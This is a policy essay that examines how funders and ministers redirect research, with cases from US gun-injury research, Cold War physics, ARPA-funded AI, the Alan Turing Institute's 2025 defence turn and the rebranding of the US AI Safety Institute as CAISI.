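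Directed research can still be worthwhile. Myers also found that the requests attracted more productive scientists, which may more than repay the extra cost. But the findings suggest that when a minister turns an institute from, say, deceptive AI to cyberattack, few of the people who studied deception will quickly become good at the new subject. Some will leave, some will describe their old work in new words, and the institute will hire others. An observer should therefore follow named researchers from year to year, because a steady headcount can hide an almost complete change of staff. Changing subject may cost less in AI than in medicine, where Myers notes that a single piece of laboratory equipment often costs more than $100,000.

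Myers studied offers of money, but threats also seem to change what scientists study, possibly at lower cost. In *Pivoting as an Adaptive Strategy to Geopolitical Tensions in U.S. Science*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) studied American scientists who came under suspicion for their links with China while the Justice Department was pursuing economic espionage. Using difference-in-differences, they compared 6,926 scientists who had written at least three papers with colleagues in China with 13,685 matched scientists who had worked only with colleagues in other foreign countries. From 2019, the scientists with links to China received 17.5% less federal money a year than expected from the comparison group's trend. They also moved further from their old topics, judging by the journals they cited.

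Many of these scientists changed topic before they had won any new grant, so new funding alone does not explain the change. This roughly fits what we would expect from anticipatory compliance. Those who changed topic mostly avoided losing federal funding, except in sensitive fields such as nanotechnology. By the end of 2021, 92% of the group were still publishing, compared with 95% of the comparison group. One weakness of the estimate is that the pandemic closed China's borders in 2020, which would have disrupted these scientists' research under any American policy, although the shift in topics began in 2019.

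### American gun research after 1996

The best-known case of a legislature apparently shutting down a field with a budget clause is American research on gun injuries. In 1993 a study funded by the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the national public health agency, linked guns in the home to a higher risk of homicide. The National Rifle Association lobbied Congress, and in 1996 Representative Jay Dickey added a clause to a spending bill, barring the use of CDC injury-prevention money "to advocate or promote gun control". Congress also moved $2.6 million, exactly what the CDC had been spending on gun injury research, to research on brain injuries.

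*Frozen Funding on Firearm Research* explains that the Dickey Amendment did not prohibit research, though people read it that way. Daniel Webster, who directed a gun policy centre at Johns Hopkins University, told the magazine Hopkins Bloomberg Public Health that belief in a ban was "a misunderstanding". The misunderstanding still held research back, and by 2012 the CDC's spending on firearm research had fallen by 96%. In 2011 Congress extended the amendment's wording to the NIH.

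The CDC's spending undoubtedly fell, but it is harder to tell how much research the country lost. The largest estimate comes from David Stark and Nigam Shah. According to The Trace (2017), a news site that covers gun violence, they assumed that the government studies a cause of death more if it kills more people. From the pattern across other causes of death, they predicted that gun deaths should have attracted nearly $1.4 billion in federal funding and 38,897 publications between 2004 and 2014. Gun deaths actually attracted $22.1 million (less than 2% of the predicted funding) and 1,738 publications (less than 5% of the predicted number).

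This shows that gun research was tiny for the size of the problem, but without data from before the amendment, it doesn't show that the amendment was the cause. Gun injuries might have been just as neglected in 1990, when anyone could freely fund research on them. Measuring the gap against deaths also assumes that research money should be divided according to deaths, which is a view about priorities.

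In *Research Into Gun Violence Plunged Over 15 Year Period*, Ted Alcorn (2016) tracked publications over time. He found that gun violence's share of all scientific research rose until the mid-1990s and then fell by 64% over fifteen years. Alcorn worked for Everytown for Gun Safety, a campaign group that supported the study. Its press release, *New Study Finds 64 Percent Decrease in Gun Violence Research* (2016), wrongly described the finding as a 64% fall in the number of articles. That number stayed roughly level while the rest of science grew, so the press release confused amount with share, as in the case of the invented institute. Alcorn was more careful, and said it was still an open question how much of the change came from funding.

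Chien, Gakh and colleagues (2020) give the most detailed timeline in *Temporal trend of research related to gun violence from 1981 to 2018*. They used 770 pairs of keywords to search a large journal database, removed irrelevant papers by hand and calculated gun papers as a share of all papers in the relevant disciplines. They then used joinpoint regression, which fits a series of trend lines and estimates the years when the slope changed.

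| Period | Change per year in gun research's share of papers |
|---|---|
| 1984–1996 | +17.8% |
| 1996–2002 | +3.0% (not distinguishable from zero) |
| 2002–2011 | −8.4% |
| 2011–2018 | +20.4% |

Growth stopped in 1996, but this is weaker evidence against the amendment's defenders than it looks. A study takes years to get from grant to journal, so the effect of a cut in 1996 should have appeared a little later. Gun homicides had also been falling fast since their peak in 1993, and researchers may have lost interest as the public did. The long decline from 2002, which more than halved the field's share, fits the delay better.

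The recovery is even harder to explain by federal money, because it began before the money returned. Congress clarified in 2018 that the CDC could study gun violence but provided no funds for it, according to the congressional Joint Economic Committee. Regular funding resumed only around 2020. By then, gun research's share of publications had been growing by a fifth each year since 2011, the year Congress extended the restriction to the NIH. The shooting at Sandy Hook Elementary School in December 2012 probably drew researchers to the subject, and President Obama then told the health agencies to support such research. The National Institute of Justice, the Justice Department's research arm, awarded nearly $2 million for it in 2014.

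When federal money returned, the sums were much larger. The Trace (2024) put annual spending at under $500,000 on average from 2005 to 2015. Lin, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Public health and criminal justice funding for firearm injury prevention research*, counted grants from five federal agencies and found an average of about $54 million a year from 2020 to 2022. The two counts probably don't include the same things, but differences in definition are unlikely to explain such a large gap. The grants supported about 65 papers a year, and more will have come out since, given the usual delay between funding and publication. The number of researchers recovered more slowly than the number of papers. Alcorn noted that only about a dozen researchers were actively publishing in any given year, and that the rebound of 2013 and 2014 had not yet brought in many more.

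The National Institute of Justice had kept funding gun research throughout, but Lin and colleagues' figures suggest that the health agencies' work had not simply moved there. Suicide accounts for more than half of American gun deaths. It was the subject of 57% of the papers that health agencies funded, but only 7% of those that the justice institute funded. A criminal justice body studies crime, so no one should expect it to take over a health agency's questions.

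Together, the studies make it likely that the Dickey Amendment reduced gun research for a decade or more. They don't support any exact figure for the loss, and certainly not the 37,000 missing papers found by subtracting the actual total from the predicted one.

### Forman, Kevles and Cold War physics

Estimating a shortfall requires some idea of what research would otherwise have been done, and historians of physics have argued for decades about whether anyone can know that. After the Second World War, the American armed forces paid for nearly all academic physics. *Cold War Classroom* (Kaiser, 2020) gives the historian Paul Forman's figures for their share of research funds, which was 96% in 1949 and 98% in 1954. The military also founded entire laboratories that universities managed. Stuart Leslie's history of the period describes MIT's Lincoln Laboratory for air defence and Stanford's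 for electronic countermeasures, as discussed in Understanding Society's *Science policy and the Cold War* (2017).

Forman argued in 1987 that this money changed what physicists studied. The armed services wanted devices, such as better radar and more accurate clocks, and physicists turned towards the techniques behind them and away from fundamental questions. The physicists believed they were choosing freely, but Forman thought they had only "the illusion of autonomy". In *The politics of big science in the Cold War*, Wang contrasts Forman with his main opponent by saying that Forman saw physicists as being used by American society more than they used it.

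That opponent, Daniel Kevles, described in *Cold war and hot physics* a field that had flourished and diversified under military patronage. Physicists who wanted to study the smallest particles got their accelerators, and others developed microelectronics. His deeper objection was to the idea of distortion itself, which assumes that physics has a natural course it would follow if no patron interfered. But somebody has always paid for physics, whether princes, universities, industrialists or governments, and each of them wanted something.

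Wang's own case partly supports Kevles. In 1957 physicists at Stanford asked three federal agencies for $78 million to build an electron accelerator two miles long. They justified it almost entirely by its value to high energy physics, and privately they preferred the Navy as a patron because it left universities more freedom than the Atomic Energy Commission did. In 1959 President Eisenhower asked Congress for $100 million to build it. The physicists do not seem to have been following orders. Forman could reply that Washington was interested because of the competition with the Soviet Union, and that a patron shapes a field by choosing which of its members' proposals to fund.

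Some of the dispute comes from looking at individual physicists in some cases and at the whole field in others. *Device Physics vis-à-vis Fundamental Physics in Cold War America* (2006) returns to the physicists whose field Forman had used as his example and finds that the same people worked simultaneously on military devices and fundamental problems. This is good evidence against the claim that military money turned thinkers into engineers, but it leaves open whether the field as a whole, including its new recruits, grew mostly toward device work.

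Kevles's objection is right, but it doesn't invalidate the four steps for judging an AI institute. The steps compare an institute's work with its own earlier programme and with the work of similar institutes that nobody redirected, then test whether a particular act caused the difference. This doesn't require safety research to have a natural course. The objection does mean that we can't treat the earlier programme as neutral, because ministers chose UK AISI's first priorities in 2023, just as their successors chose later ones. A measured fall in safety work from the earlier level is evidence of a change, but whether that level was right needs a separate argument.

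### The Mansfield Amendment and American AI

American AI research provides a test of both historians' claims, because Congress abruptly changed the terms of its military funding. In the 1960s the Pentagon's Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA) funded most of the country's academic AI research, mainly at MIT, Stanford and Carnegie Mellon. It made large grants to groups it trusted and mostly let them choose their own problems, and they worked on game-playing, theorem-proving and robots that stacked blocks. In 1969, as opposition to the Vietnam War grew, Senator Mike Mansfield persuaded Congress to bar the Defense Department from funding research without "a direct and apparent relationship to a specific military function".

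Mansfield wanted civilian agencies to take over basic research, but his law, which was meant to reduce the military's role in universities, made much of academic AI more military. The National Science Foundation picked up some projects but had far too little money to replace ARPA in AI. ARPA kept funding the field and asked for more in return. It paid for a five-year programme on understanding speech, with set targets, and let it end in 1976 without the continuation researchers had hoped for. At the research institute SRI, ARPA stopped supporting Shakey, a robot that planned its own route through rooms, and the group took up work that included a system for answering questions about Navy ships.

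The case supports Forman's view fairly well. When ARPA changed its terms, the research topics changed too, and researchers who had felt free discovered how much their freedom had depended on ARPA's indulgence. But the case also supports Kevles, because the block-stacking robots of the 1960s were no more AI's natural course than the Navy's database was. ARPA's generous funding had largely created the field, and nobody knows what American AI would have looked like without it.

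The effect of the amendment itself is less clear. Congress softened its strict wording after a year, although ARPA's managers kept asking for military relevance. George Heilmeier, who became director in 1975, pressed the AI groups hard for practical results. By then the field had also broken some large promises. Britain is a rough comparison, because its AI funding shrank after the Lighthill report of 1973 even though it had no equivalent of the Mansfield Amendment. The comparison is imperfect, since the report could also have influenced American officials, but it suggests that disappointment alone would have reduced American AI researchers' freedom somewhat.

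## The Alan Turing Institute's turn to defence

In July 2025 a British minister asked the Alan Turing Institute for research with an obvious use in defence, roughly what ARPA had wanted from American AI laboratories in the 1970s. The institute was an independent charity, and its managers had already decided to end most of its projects. An assessment of the minister's intervention therefore needs to separate the changes he caused from those already under way.

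David Cameron's government set up the institute in 2015 to study data science, and it took on AI two years later. Its founders were five universities: Cambridge, Edinburgh, Oxford, Warwick and University College London. They are still members of the charity, alongside EPSRC, its main funder.

### The expert review and the £100 million grant

In 2023 EPSRC asked a panel of outside experts, chaired by the computer scientist Nick Jennings, whether it should keep funding the institute. In its report, EPSRC's *Quinquennial Review of The Alan Turing Institute* (2024), the panel saw "clear value" in the research and singled out work on checking AI models for fairness, as well as a centre that brings researchers and officials together on security.

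The panel was much harsher about how the institute was run. The founding agreement gave each board member a veto, which slowed decisions, and the panel called the governance structure "a hindrance". The founding universities kept this power although they no longer provided core funding. The panel also found it difficult to tell from the institute's documents how it had used EPSRC's core funding.

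The EPSRC panel recommended at least £15 million a year in further core funding, on condition that the institute reform its governance, clarify its strategy, and produce a financial plan and an implementation plan. The implementation plan had to name the existing activities that the institute would stop or repurpose. The panel set this requirement more than a year before the minister wrote his letter.

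The institute's strategy, known as Turing 2.0, dated from March 2023 and had three "grand challenges": defence and national security, environment and sustainability, and health care. The panel supported all three and did not ask the institute to concentrate on defence. It also warned of a possible tension between defence partnerships and responsible innovation, and wanted the institute to build its ethical findings into its other research.

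EPSRC awarded the institute £100 million in May 2024. According to the Alan Turing Institute's *Annual Report 2024-25* (2025), the payments rise from £18 million in the first year to £22 million in 2028–29, with a review midway. The award made the institute's funding more secure, because it had relied on one-year grants that made it risky to start long projects. The money was also meant to support more than the three challenges. In *£100 million investment in The Alan Turing Institute announced*, UKRI promised activity to give Britain "a fair digital society".

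### Cuts and complaints before the letter

Jean Innes, a former civil servant who had become chief executive in July 2023, began cutting the number of projects. Around 1 April 2025, a press report in Slashdot's *Alan Turing Institute Plans Revamp in Face of Criticism and Technological Change* said that the institute would close or hand over almost a quarter of its 101 initiatives and give priority to defence, environment and health. Later that month Mark Girolami, the chief scientist, said that only 22 of 104 projects would go forward, according to the BBC's *Minister tells Turing AI institute to focus on defence* (2025). On 19 May a member of the House of Lords said that at least 21 projects were closing and that three of the four science directors had resigned, according to *Science and Innovation* (2025) on Parallel Parliament, a website that republishes parliamentary records.

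These figures probably differ because they count different things. The institute seems to have shut or given away 20 to 25 projects early and let most of the others finish without renewing them.

The institute also spent £9.2 million more than it received in the year to March 2025, after a deficit of £8.8 million the year before. It used reserves to cover the gap, which arose partly because it was starting new projects while still reviewing the old ones. Its trustees expected the restructuring to bring back a surplus, so some cuts were likely whoever was technology secretary.

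Many staff had lost confidence in their leaders by then. More than 180 signed a letter in early 2024 after the institute appointed four men to senior posts, according to BusinessCloud. At the end of that year, 93 signed a letter expressing no confidence in the leadership. An anonymous whistleblower also complained to UKRI, which passed the complaint to the institute to investigate. The institute said an independent investigation had found no concerns.

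### Kyle's letter and the institute's reply

In early July 2025 Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, wrote to Doug Gurr, the institute's chair and a former head of Amazon in Britain. Kyle wanted the institute to prioritise defence, national security and "sovereign capabilities", meaning technology that Britain controls for itself. Its other work "would need to be reoriented to support this renewed focus", according to Computer Weekly's *Alan Turing Institute refocuses on security following Peter Kyle intervention*. He also wanted an executive team with suitable experience to lead the change.

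Staff alleged a threat to withdraw the institute's funding unless it turned to defence, but Kyle's letter was less blunt. *Technology secretary demands national AI institute focus on defence* (Villegas, 2025) quotes him as saying that the institute should continue to receive what it needed to carry out its reforms. The government would keep its defence and security research funding at the current level for three years and place more of its security staff inside the institute. But the "longer-term funding arrangement" could come under review in 2026, and further government investment would depend on delivery of his vision. Kyle acknowledged that the institute was independent but argued that its reliance on public funding made value for money imperative.

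On 15 August Innes and Gurr published their reply to Kyle, agreeing to "step up" work on defence, national security and sovereign capabilities. They had already set up a working group with government officials, according to The Stack, and promised closer relations with the defence and security services at board level. Some observers had expected the institute to resist. The day before the reply, Alex Chalmers, an editor at the magazine Works in Progress, wrote in UnHerd (2025) that Innes and Gurr had told staff they had no plans to change the institute's focus. He thought they were playing the government off against EPSRC until ministers lost interest.

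According to Times Higher Education's *Turing to ‘step up’ defence work after government pressure* (2025), the reply also limited the other two challenges, environment and health, to work that could "support the government's missions" and interest private donors. The 2023 strategy had not required this justification.

Innes resigned on 27 August, according to the institute's accounts, and announced it on 4 September. She said the reorganisation was nearly finished and it was the right time for new leadership. Government sources pointed journalists to Kyle's letter instead, according to News Sniffer's *Head of UK’s beleaguered Alan Turing Institute resigns*. Both explanations may be true, since her staff had been in open revolt for months. Kyle left his post in a reshuffle that September, but his successor, Liz Kendall, did not reverse the policy.

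In October the institute announced a new programme, with missions in defence, environment and health, and confirmed that it had closed, completed or spun out 78 projects. The board had commissioned Blythe Crawford, a former Royal Air Force air commodore, to advise it on supporting the government's defence ambitions.

### The charity regulator and the reviews of 2026

In August 2025 staff had taken their complaints to the Charity Commission, which regulates charities in England and Wales. They raised eight concerns, according to The Guardian's *Staff at UK's top AI institute complain to watchdog* (2025). They accused the trustees of failing to provide strategic direction or hold managers to account, and described a culture of "fear, exclusion, and defensiveness". They also warned that the government's threats over funding could make the institute collapse. Horton's *New Turing Programme Aims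 to Harness AI for National Priorities* (2025) reported that Gurr told the BBC outside investigators had examined every concern and found "no substance".

The commission first assessed whether it had any regulatory role, according to Civil Society's *Commission assesses restructure concerns at Alan Turing Institute*, and in March 2026 it gave the institute advice. It could examine how trustees reached a decision, but it could do little about the government's part because it cannot make a minister withdraw a letter or a research council renew a grant.

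UKRI published its midterm review on 2 April 2026, about six months before the grant's halfway point. The reviewers praised the institute's science but found its value for money and alignment with national strategy "not yet satisfactory", according to UKRI's *Review to help shape next phase of The Alan Turing Institute*. They recommended a single mission with "national resilience, security and defence at its core". They also wanted the institute to bring back external scientific advice, which suggests it had none during its largest reorganisation.

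The 2024 panel supported three challenges, but the panel that reviewed the institute two years later wanted a single mission. UKRI describes the second review as independent, and its panel may well have reached this view on the merits, since the government had committed to much higher defence spending between the two reviews. But according to Parallel Parliament's *Alan Turing Institute* (2025), the science minister, Patrick Vallance, told Parliament in September 2025 that the government was working closely with UKRI and the institute to deliver Kyle's vision. The review is therefore weak evidence that Kyle's plan was right, because UKRI was helping to carry out the plan before it commissioned the review.

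UKRI told the institute to produce a plan by September 2026, under a new chief executive, George Williamson. In October Williamson argued publicly that Britain needed its own AI because other countries could cut off the systems it relied on (Stan, *UK can't rely on AI that could be switched off*, 2026). On 30 November a further review found "positive progress" towards value for money (Times Higher Education, *Alan Turing Institute making progress on 'value for money'*, 2026), which an institute can improve whether it does more safety research or less.

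### Which projects closed, and when

Before the pressure began, much of the institute's safety work concerned ethics, discrimination, human rights and online abuse. UK AISI, not the institute, had the job of being Britain's main tester of advanced AI models. Some of the institute's safety work was influential. In December 2024 the Council of Europe, the continent's main human rights organisation, adopted a method that Turing researchers had developed for assessing the human rights risks of AI systems, according to the Alan Turing Institute's *Impact*.

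The institute came under pressure on two separate occasions. EPSRC made its core funding conditional on a narrower programme in 2024, and Kyle asked for a defence focus and new leaders in 2025. The record of project numbers shows whether the institute's changes came before or after each demand.

| Date | What the institute or others disclosed |
|---|---|
| March 2024 | EPSRC publishes the review requiring a list of activities to stop |
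| About 1 April 2025 | Almost a quarter of 101 initiatives to close or move elsewhere |
| April 2025 | 22 of 104 projects to go forward |
| 19 May 2025 | At least 21 projects closing |
| July 2025 | Kyle's letter |
| August 2025 | About 50 staff, a tenth of the workforce, at risk of redundancy |
| October 2025 | 78 projects closed, completed or spun out |

If 22 of 104 projects were to go forward in April, the institute was planning to end 82. By October it had ended 78, so Kyle's letter had not increased the number of closures by then. Girolami's statement is the best evidence for this because it predates the letter. The trustees also wrote in their annual report that they made the decisions in the year to March 2025, but they signed the report after the dispute and had a motive to present the cuts as their own.

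EPSRC's conditions and the deficit explain the spring cuts well enough, though the managers could also have been anticipating what the minister wanted. Labour had won the election in July 2024, and staff alleged that Kyle had threatened the institute's funding earlier in 2025. But the plan Innes described that spring still had the three priorities of 2023, so any anticipation had not yet led the managers to demote environment and health.

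The subjects of the closed projects are harder to establish, because published accounts of the 78 do not sort them by topic. The Guardian named seven projects in August 2025:

| Project | Outcome | Mainly about |
|---|---|---|
| AI systems to detect online harms | Closing | Online safety |
| Social bias in AI outcomes | Closing | AI ethics and safety |
| Effects of AI on human rights and democracy | Paused | AI ethics and safety |
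| A global approach to AI ethics | Paused | AI ethics and safety |
| Tools for housing policy | Closing | Cities and inequality |
| Effects of major policies on health inequality | Closing | Health |
| How the government and media interact | Closing | Politics |

Four of the seven projects concerned AI safety, ethics or online harm, on the broad definition that DSIT used in 2023, but none was about loss of control or testing advanced models. One concerned health and none concerned the environment. A newspaper may have picked the projects its readers would care about, so four in seven is not a reliable estimate for all 78. The article appeared five weeks after Kyle's letter, but this does not show when the decisions were made, and some of these projects may have been among the 21 closing in May.

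The institute's October 2025 programme kept two environmental missions, on forecasting and on cutting emissions, and a health mission that builds computer models of individual patients' hearts. It had no mission for ethics or online safety. In their place, the institute described a "developing" function for digital society and policy, which would respond to demand. Both co-directors of its Public Policy Programme had left by September.

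The record therefore does not show that health and environment lost more than safety in 2025. If anything, ethics and online safety lost more, because the institute stopped treating them as a main line of work. Health may since have lost as much. In October 2026 an advertisement in the Alan Turing Institute's *Vacancy Search Results* listed its strategic areas as environment, sustainability, defence and national security, and fundamental AI research, but not health. One job advertisement is weak evidence, but the omission is consistent with UKRI's call for a single mission.

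Some of the new research is also about safety. The October programme included a mission to protect power, transport and other essential systems from cyberattack. One part of it evaluates AI software by testing it against realistic attacks on such systems. Another part, a tool called Smoke and Mirrors, imitates an industrial control system so that malicious software reveals what it would do. This is useful security research, but it uses AI for defence rather than studying harm from AI. Before Kyle wrote, the institute had also become a founding member of the Laboratory for AI Security Research, a partnership of companies, universities and government that studies security threats related to AI.

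Most of the ethics projects that closed in 2025 would probably have closed even without the letter. The funder had ordered the institute's managers to do fewer things, and they chose to close these projects, although EPSRC's panel had asked for more attention to responsible AI. But the institute had said that it would reinvest the savings, and the letter affected where that money could go. After Innes resigned, Gurr and other executives allegedly told staff that digital society and policy did not interest ministers, according to Times Higher Education's *UK’s AI powerhouse hopes undermined by Turing pivot, say critics* (2025). If that account is right, the minister's pressure made the lost work much less likely to return. This counts as displacement at the Turing, but the loss to the country is smaller, and its size is unknown, because some projects were spun out and universities may have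 continued others.

### Whether the institute needed one focus

The Centre for British Progress, a think tank, published the best-known attack on the institute a few weeks after the letter. It wanted the government to dismantle and rebuild the Turing, with a new board and a chief executive from defence, according to UKTN's *Alan Turing Institute must be rebuilt from 'ground up', says think tank*. It argued that the institute had spread itself across health, the environment and ethics while falling behind the leading AI research. Ben Johnson, who co-wrote the report, said the institute had "failed to deliver".

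The institute's accounts support the charge that it was doing too much. It spent £58.1 million in 2024–25, or a little over half a million pounds for each of about 100 projects, before deducting rent and administration. No one could build a leading language model with that, and a single university could run many projects of that size. Academics had made the same complaint to the 2024 panel. Chalmers added that the Turing had been slow to see the importance of large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT, and had become absorbed in politicised arguments about ethics. Missing the main development in AI is a serious failure for a national AI institute, and good work on weather forecasting doesn't excuse it.

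The critics also had a decent reason to choose defence. Chalmers thought the defence team, which worked separately from the rest of the institute and hired people from outside universities, had the best reputation in the field. It also did research that universities find hard to do, because the work needs secret data and customers in the security services. But the institute had not ignored defence, if that is what the think tank believed. The subsidiary that received money from the institute's defence and security partnership brought in £14.4 million in 2024–25, almost 30% of the institute's income.

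Opponents of the new focus mostly accepted that the institute had been badly run. Staff had blamed their own board in the complaint to the Charity Commission, and several wanted more leadership changes after Innes left. But opponents argued that bad management did not justify a defence mission. Timothy Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat peer who co-chairs a parliamentary group on AI, said that the defence focus wasn't "inherently problematic" but that ministers were using it as cover for institutional failure. An employee called a single focus "too narrow", since AI has uses in many areas that matter to the country. Harin Sellahewa, a computing professor at the University of Buckingham, warned in Times Higher Education's *Head of troubled Alan Turing Institute to step down* (2025) that the change could exclude many researchers and cause the Turing to lose its standing as a national institute.

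Clement-Jones also wanted a body that could give the government "dispassionate advice" on the ethical use of AI. The need for such advice is probably the best argument against the new focus, because an institute that depends on the armed forces and the intelligence services for most of its work is badly placed to tell them that a system is unreliable or unfair. The 2024 panel said that a national institute must be independent and free of vested interests, and noted the possible conflict with defence partners. Critics of the old institute can reply that its plentiful ethical advice had little effect on how Britain used AI, though the Council of Europe's decision is evidence against this.

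The case for fewer projects was much stronger than the case for a single defence mission. EPSRC's panel had already secured a reduction in projects while keeping all three challenges. By July 2025 the institute had barely started to carry out its three-part strategy, so nobody had shown that the strategy was failing.

Under the rule about questions and answers, Kyle was entitled to say what future public money should buy, and he did not ask the institute to alter a finding. But two of his requests went further than a customer's right to specify what it buys. He asked the institute to reorient all its non-defence activity, including work that other funders had paid for. He also asked for different people to run the institute, which is a charity whose trustees are legally responsible for choosing who runs it.

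### What charity status and the founding universities protected

The trustees had the legal power to refuse. Ministers do not appoint the chair or the chief executive and have no formal say in strategy. The trustees would have breached their duty to the charity if they had followed a minister's orders just because he gave them.

They may still decide that doing what a funder wants serves the charity best, and the accounts show why they might have thought so.

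| Source of income, 2024–25 | £ million | Share |
|---|---|---|
| EPSRC | 20.3 | 41% |
| Trading subsidiary that receives the defence and security partnership's money | 14.4 | 29% |
| Strategic and other research partners | 9.5 | 19% |
| Other research councils | 2.4 | 5% |
| Other trading, investments and donations | 2.4 | 5% |
| Total | 49.0 | 100% |

EPSRC and the defence partnership supplied about 70% of the institute's income, and the government, which wanted more defence work, could influence both. Donations came to only £0.2 million. The institute held £11.1 million in free reserves, which it estimated would cover about seven months of operating costs. The £100 million grant was due to run until 2029, which gave the trustees some room to argue, but they faced a midterm review and would later need a new grant. If the board had refused Kyle and lost the money, it could have had to close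 all its projects, including the few it was trying to protect.

The charity's legal purpose also allowed the turn to defence. Its object is "the furtherance of education for the public benefit" in the data sciences, which covers defence as well as health or ethics. The trustees could therefore drop whole subjects without changing the charity's constitution. The object gives slightly more protection against secrecy, because English law generally treats research as charitable education only if its useful results reach the public. A narrower object, such as one that named research on harm from AI, would have given the trustees a legal reason to tell Kyle that some of the work had to continue.

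Before 2024, the founding universities were better able to resist because their representatives on the board held vetoes. The Alan Turing Institute (2024) reported that they agreed to the new governance. Under the revised constitution, each founding member may have one trustee, but there must be at least as many independent trustees, and the independent chair has a casting vote. These reforms were sensible for an institute that struggled to make decisions, but they also removed the veto that a single university could have used to block a sudden change of direction. An EPSRC official advises the board without being a trustee, so the main funder takes part in its discussions through someone who does not have a trustee's duty to the charity.

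By then the universities also had less reason to use their influence. They no longer contributed to the institute's core funding, and about a quarter of its spending went to partner institutions as grants. In September 2025 a member of the House of Lords asked about claims that universities were threatening to sue over cancelled partnerships. The government said only that the institute was handling the changes itself. A university might have won compensation under a contract, but not control over the institute's priorities.

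Ministers and officials repeatedly cited the charity's independence when asked to account for events there. UKRI gave it as the reason for not investigating the whistleblower's complaint. On 18 September 2025 Vallance told Parliament about the joint effort to deliver Kyle's vision. A day later, asked about the possible closure of the Public Policy Programme, he said that the Turing was "an independent organisation" and was dealing with the matter internally, according to Parallel Parliament. The government was helping to decide what would replace the institute's ethics research, but it did not explain to the peers who asked why the institute was giving that research up.

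## The US centre for AI testing: new names, lost directors and unpublished reports

Unlike the Turing Institute, whose trustees had a legal right to refuse a minister, the US government's AI testing centre has no trustees. It is a unit of the Commerce Department, so the commerce secretary can rewrite its remit in a press release. It was called the AI Safety Institute from 2023, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) from June 2025, and the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) from autumn 2026. Between April and July 2026 it also lost two directors, and administration officials told it to stop publishing reports on AI models. Its staff continued testing, so observers have to work out which work ended and which became secret.

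### The institute's work before 2025

The AI Safety Institute published its strategy in May 2024. According to NIST (2024), its goals were to advance the science of AI safety, demonstrate and spread safe practices, and support the institutions that coordinate such work. Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* reports that Elizabeth Kelly, the institute's first director, had also stressed watermarking, which marks text or pictures so that people can tell AI made them.

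The institute did a lot in its first year. In July 2024 it published draft guidance to help developers evaluate and reduce the risks of their models, and in August it signed testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. In November it hosted the first meeting of an international network of safety institutes in San Francisco. Working with UK AISI, it tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 and published both sets of results. It also ran a consortium of more than 200 companies, universities and campaign groups, which met in person for the first time that December, according to NIST's list of the institute's news.

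This baseline is thin. The institute had existed for little more than a year, and the four-step procedure requires two. It had about a dozen staff, so one resignation could end a line of research. Republicans had promised in July 2024 to repeal President Biden's order on AI, which gave the institute much of its work, so staff may have begun to adjust their plans before the election.

### Dismissals at NIST and new terms for the consortium

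Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, and Kelly left early in February. Later that month Axios and Bloomberg reported that NIST, the institute's parent, was preparing to dismiss almost 500 probationary employees, who were new to their posts and had little legal protection. NIST eventually dismissed about 70, according to press reports that March, though others accepted the administration's offers to resign early. The institute was more exposed than older parts of NIST because nearly all its staff were recent recruits. There seems to be no public count of the institute's own losses, and the figures for NIST as a whole don't measure how far the cuts reduced safety work.

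There is better evidence of pressure on research topics. In March 2025 Wired reported that NIST had sent the consortium's members a revised research agreement. The old agreement had listed AI safety, responsible AI and AI fairness among the skills NIST wanted from members. NIST deleted all three terms, along with a passage about tools for tracing and labelling AI-made content, and asked members to prioritise "reducing ideological bias".

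The consortium no longer had a heading that covered testing models for discrimination. But NIST did not pay members for their research, so a university could still run such a study outside the consortium. The instruction probably changed what NIST learned from its partners more than what they studied. Under the rule about questions and answers, the Trump administration was entitled to make this change, because it told researchers what the government wanted to know and did not alter any findings.

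### The remit of June 2025, item by item

Lutnick announced the first renaming on 3 June 2025. In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), he complained that officials had used censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security" and said that such standards would no longer limit innovators. In the next sentence he promised that AI systems would "remain secure to our national security standards". A day later, Carvao (2025) called this language "somewhat contradictory" and thought the emphasis had moved from safety to secure innovation.

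| Item | AI Safety Institute, 2024 | CAISI, from June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Main purpose | Advance the science of AI safety | Help industry to test, secure and make use of commercial AI |
| Risks covered | AI safety in general | "Demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons" |
| Guidance | Safety practices | Security practices and voluntary standards |
| Access to models | Voluntary agreements with companies | Voluntary agreements with companies, for unclassified evaluations |
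| AI-made content | Watermarking | Not mentioned |
| Foreign AI systems | Not among the three goals | Their abilities, spread, hidden back doors and use for foreign influence |
| Other governments | Coordination among safety institutes | Resistance to "burdensome" foreign regulation, and US "dominance" of standards |
| Other US agencies | A taskforce on national security risks | Joint work with defence, energy, homeland security and intelligence bodies |

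The centre kept testing for cyber, biological and chemical risks, and the new remit made this its main safety task. MacKenzie's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation* reports that Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that campaigns for AI safeguards, welcomed "the continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name". That description fits the risk testing, but not the work on fairness or AI-made content, which the new remit left out.

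Much depends on how officials interpret "demonstrable". A tester can demonstrate that a model writes working attack code by asking it to write some. In 2025 it was much harder to demonstrate that a more advanced model would one day escape its operators' control, and an official who thought that risk speculative could have cited the word to refuse to study it. But the phrase "such as" means the list is not exhaustive, and the centre later took up loss of control.

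Lutnick also gave the testing centre some of the duties of a trade representative. If the centre found that a leading American model could not reliably refuse to help with a biological weapon, a European regulator could cite the finding as grounds for restricting the model. But the centre's remit includes resisting restrictions that it considers unnecessary. The institute did not have this conflict in 2024, and Lutnick created it without needing any action by Congress. Nobody has shown that it changed a result.

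### The events of 2026

| Date | Event | Reason officials gave |
|---|---|---|
| April | White House removes Collin Burns as director after four days | Unclear |
| 5 May | NIST announces testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI | To assess advanced models and their national security risks |
| Later | Commerce Department deletes the announcement | None |
| 2 June | President Trump orders a classified benchmarking process | To protect critical infrastructure from cyberattack |
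| By 9 June | Officials tell the centre to stop publishing reports on models | To let agencies carry out the order, amid fears of misuse |
| 20 July | Commerce confirms that the next director, Chris Fall, has resigned | Unclear |
| 29 September | Trump orders a change of vocabulary from "AI" to "super intelligence" | His preferred term |
| November | Press reports that centre officials were asked to report informally to the White House | None |

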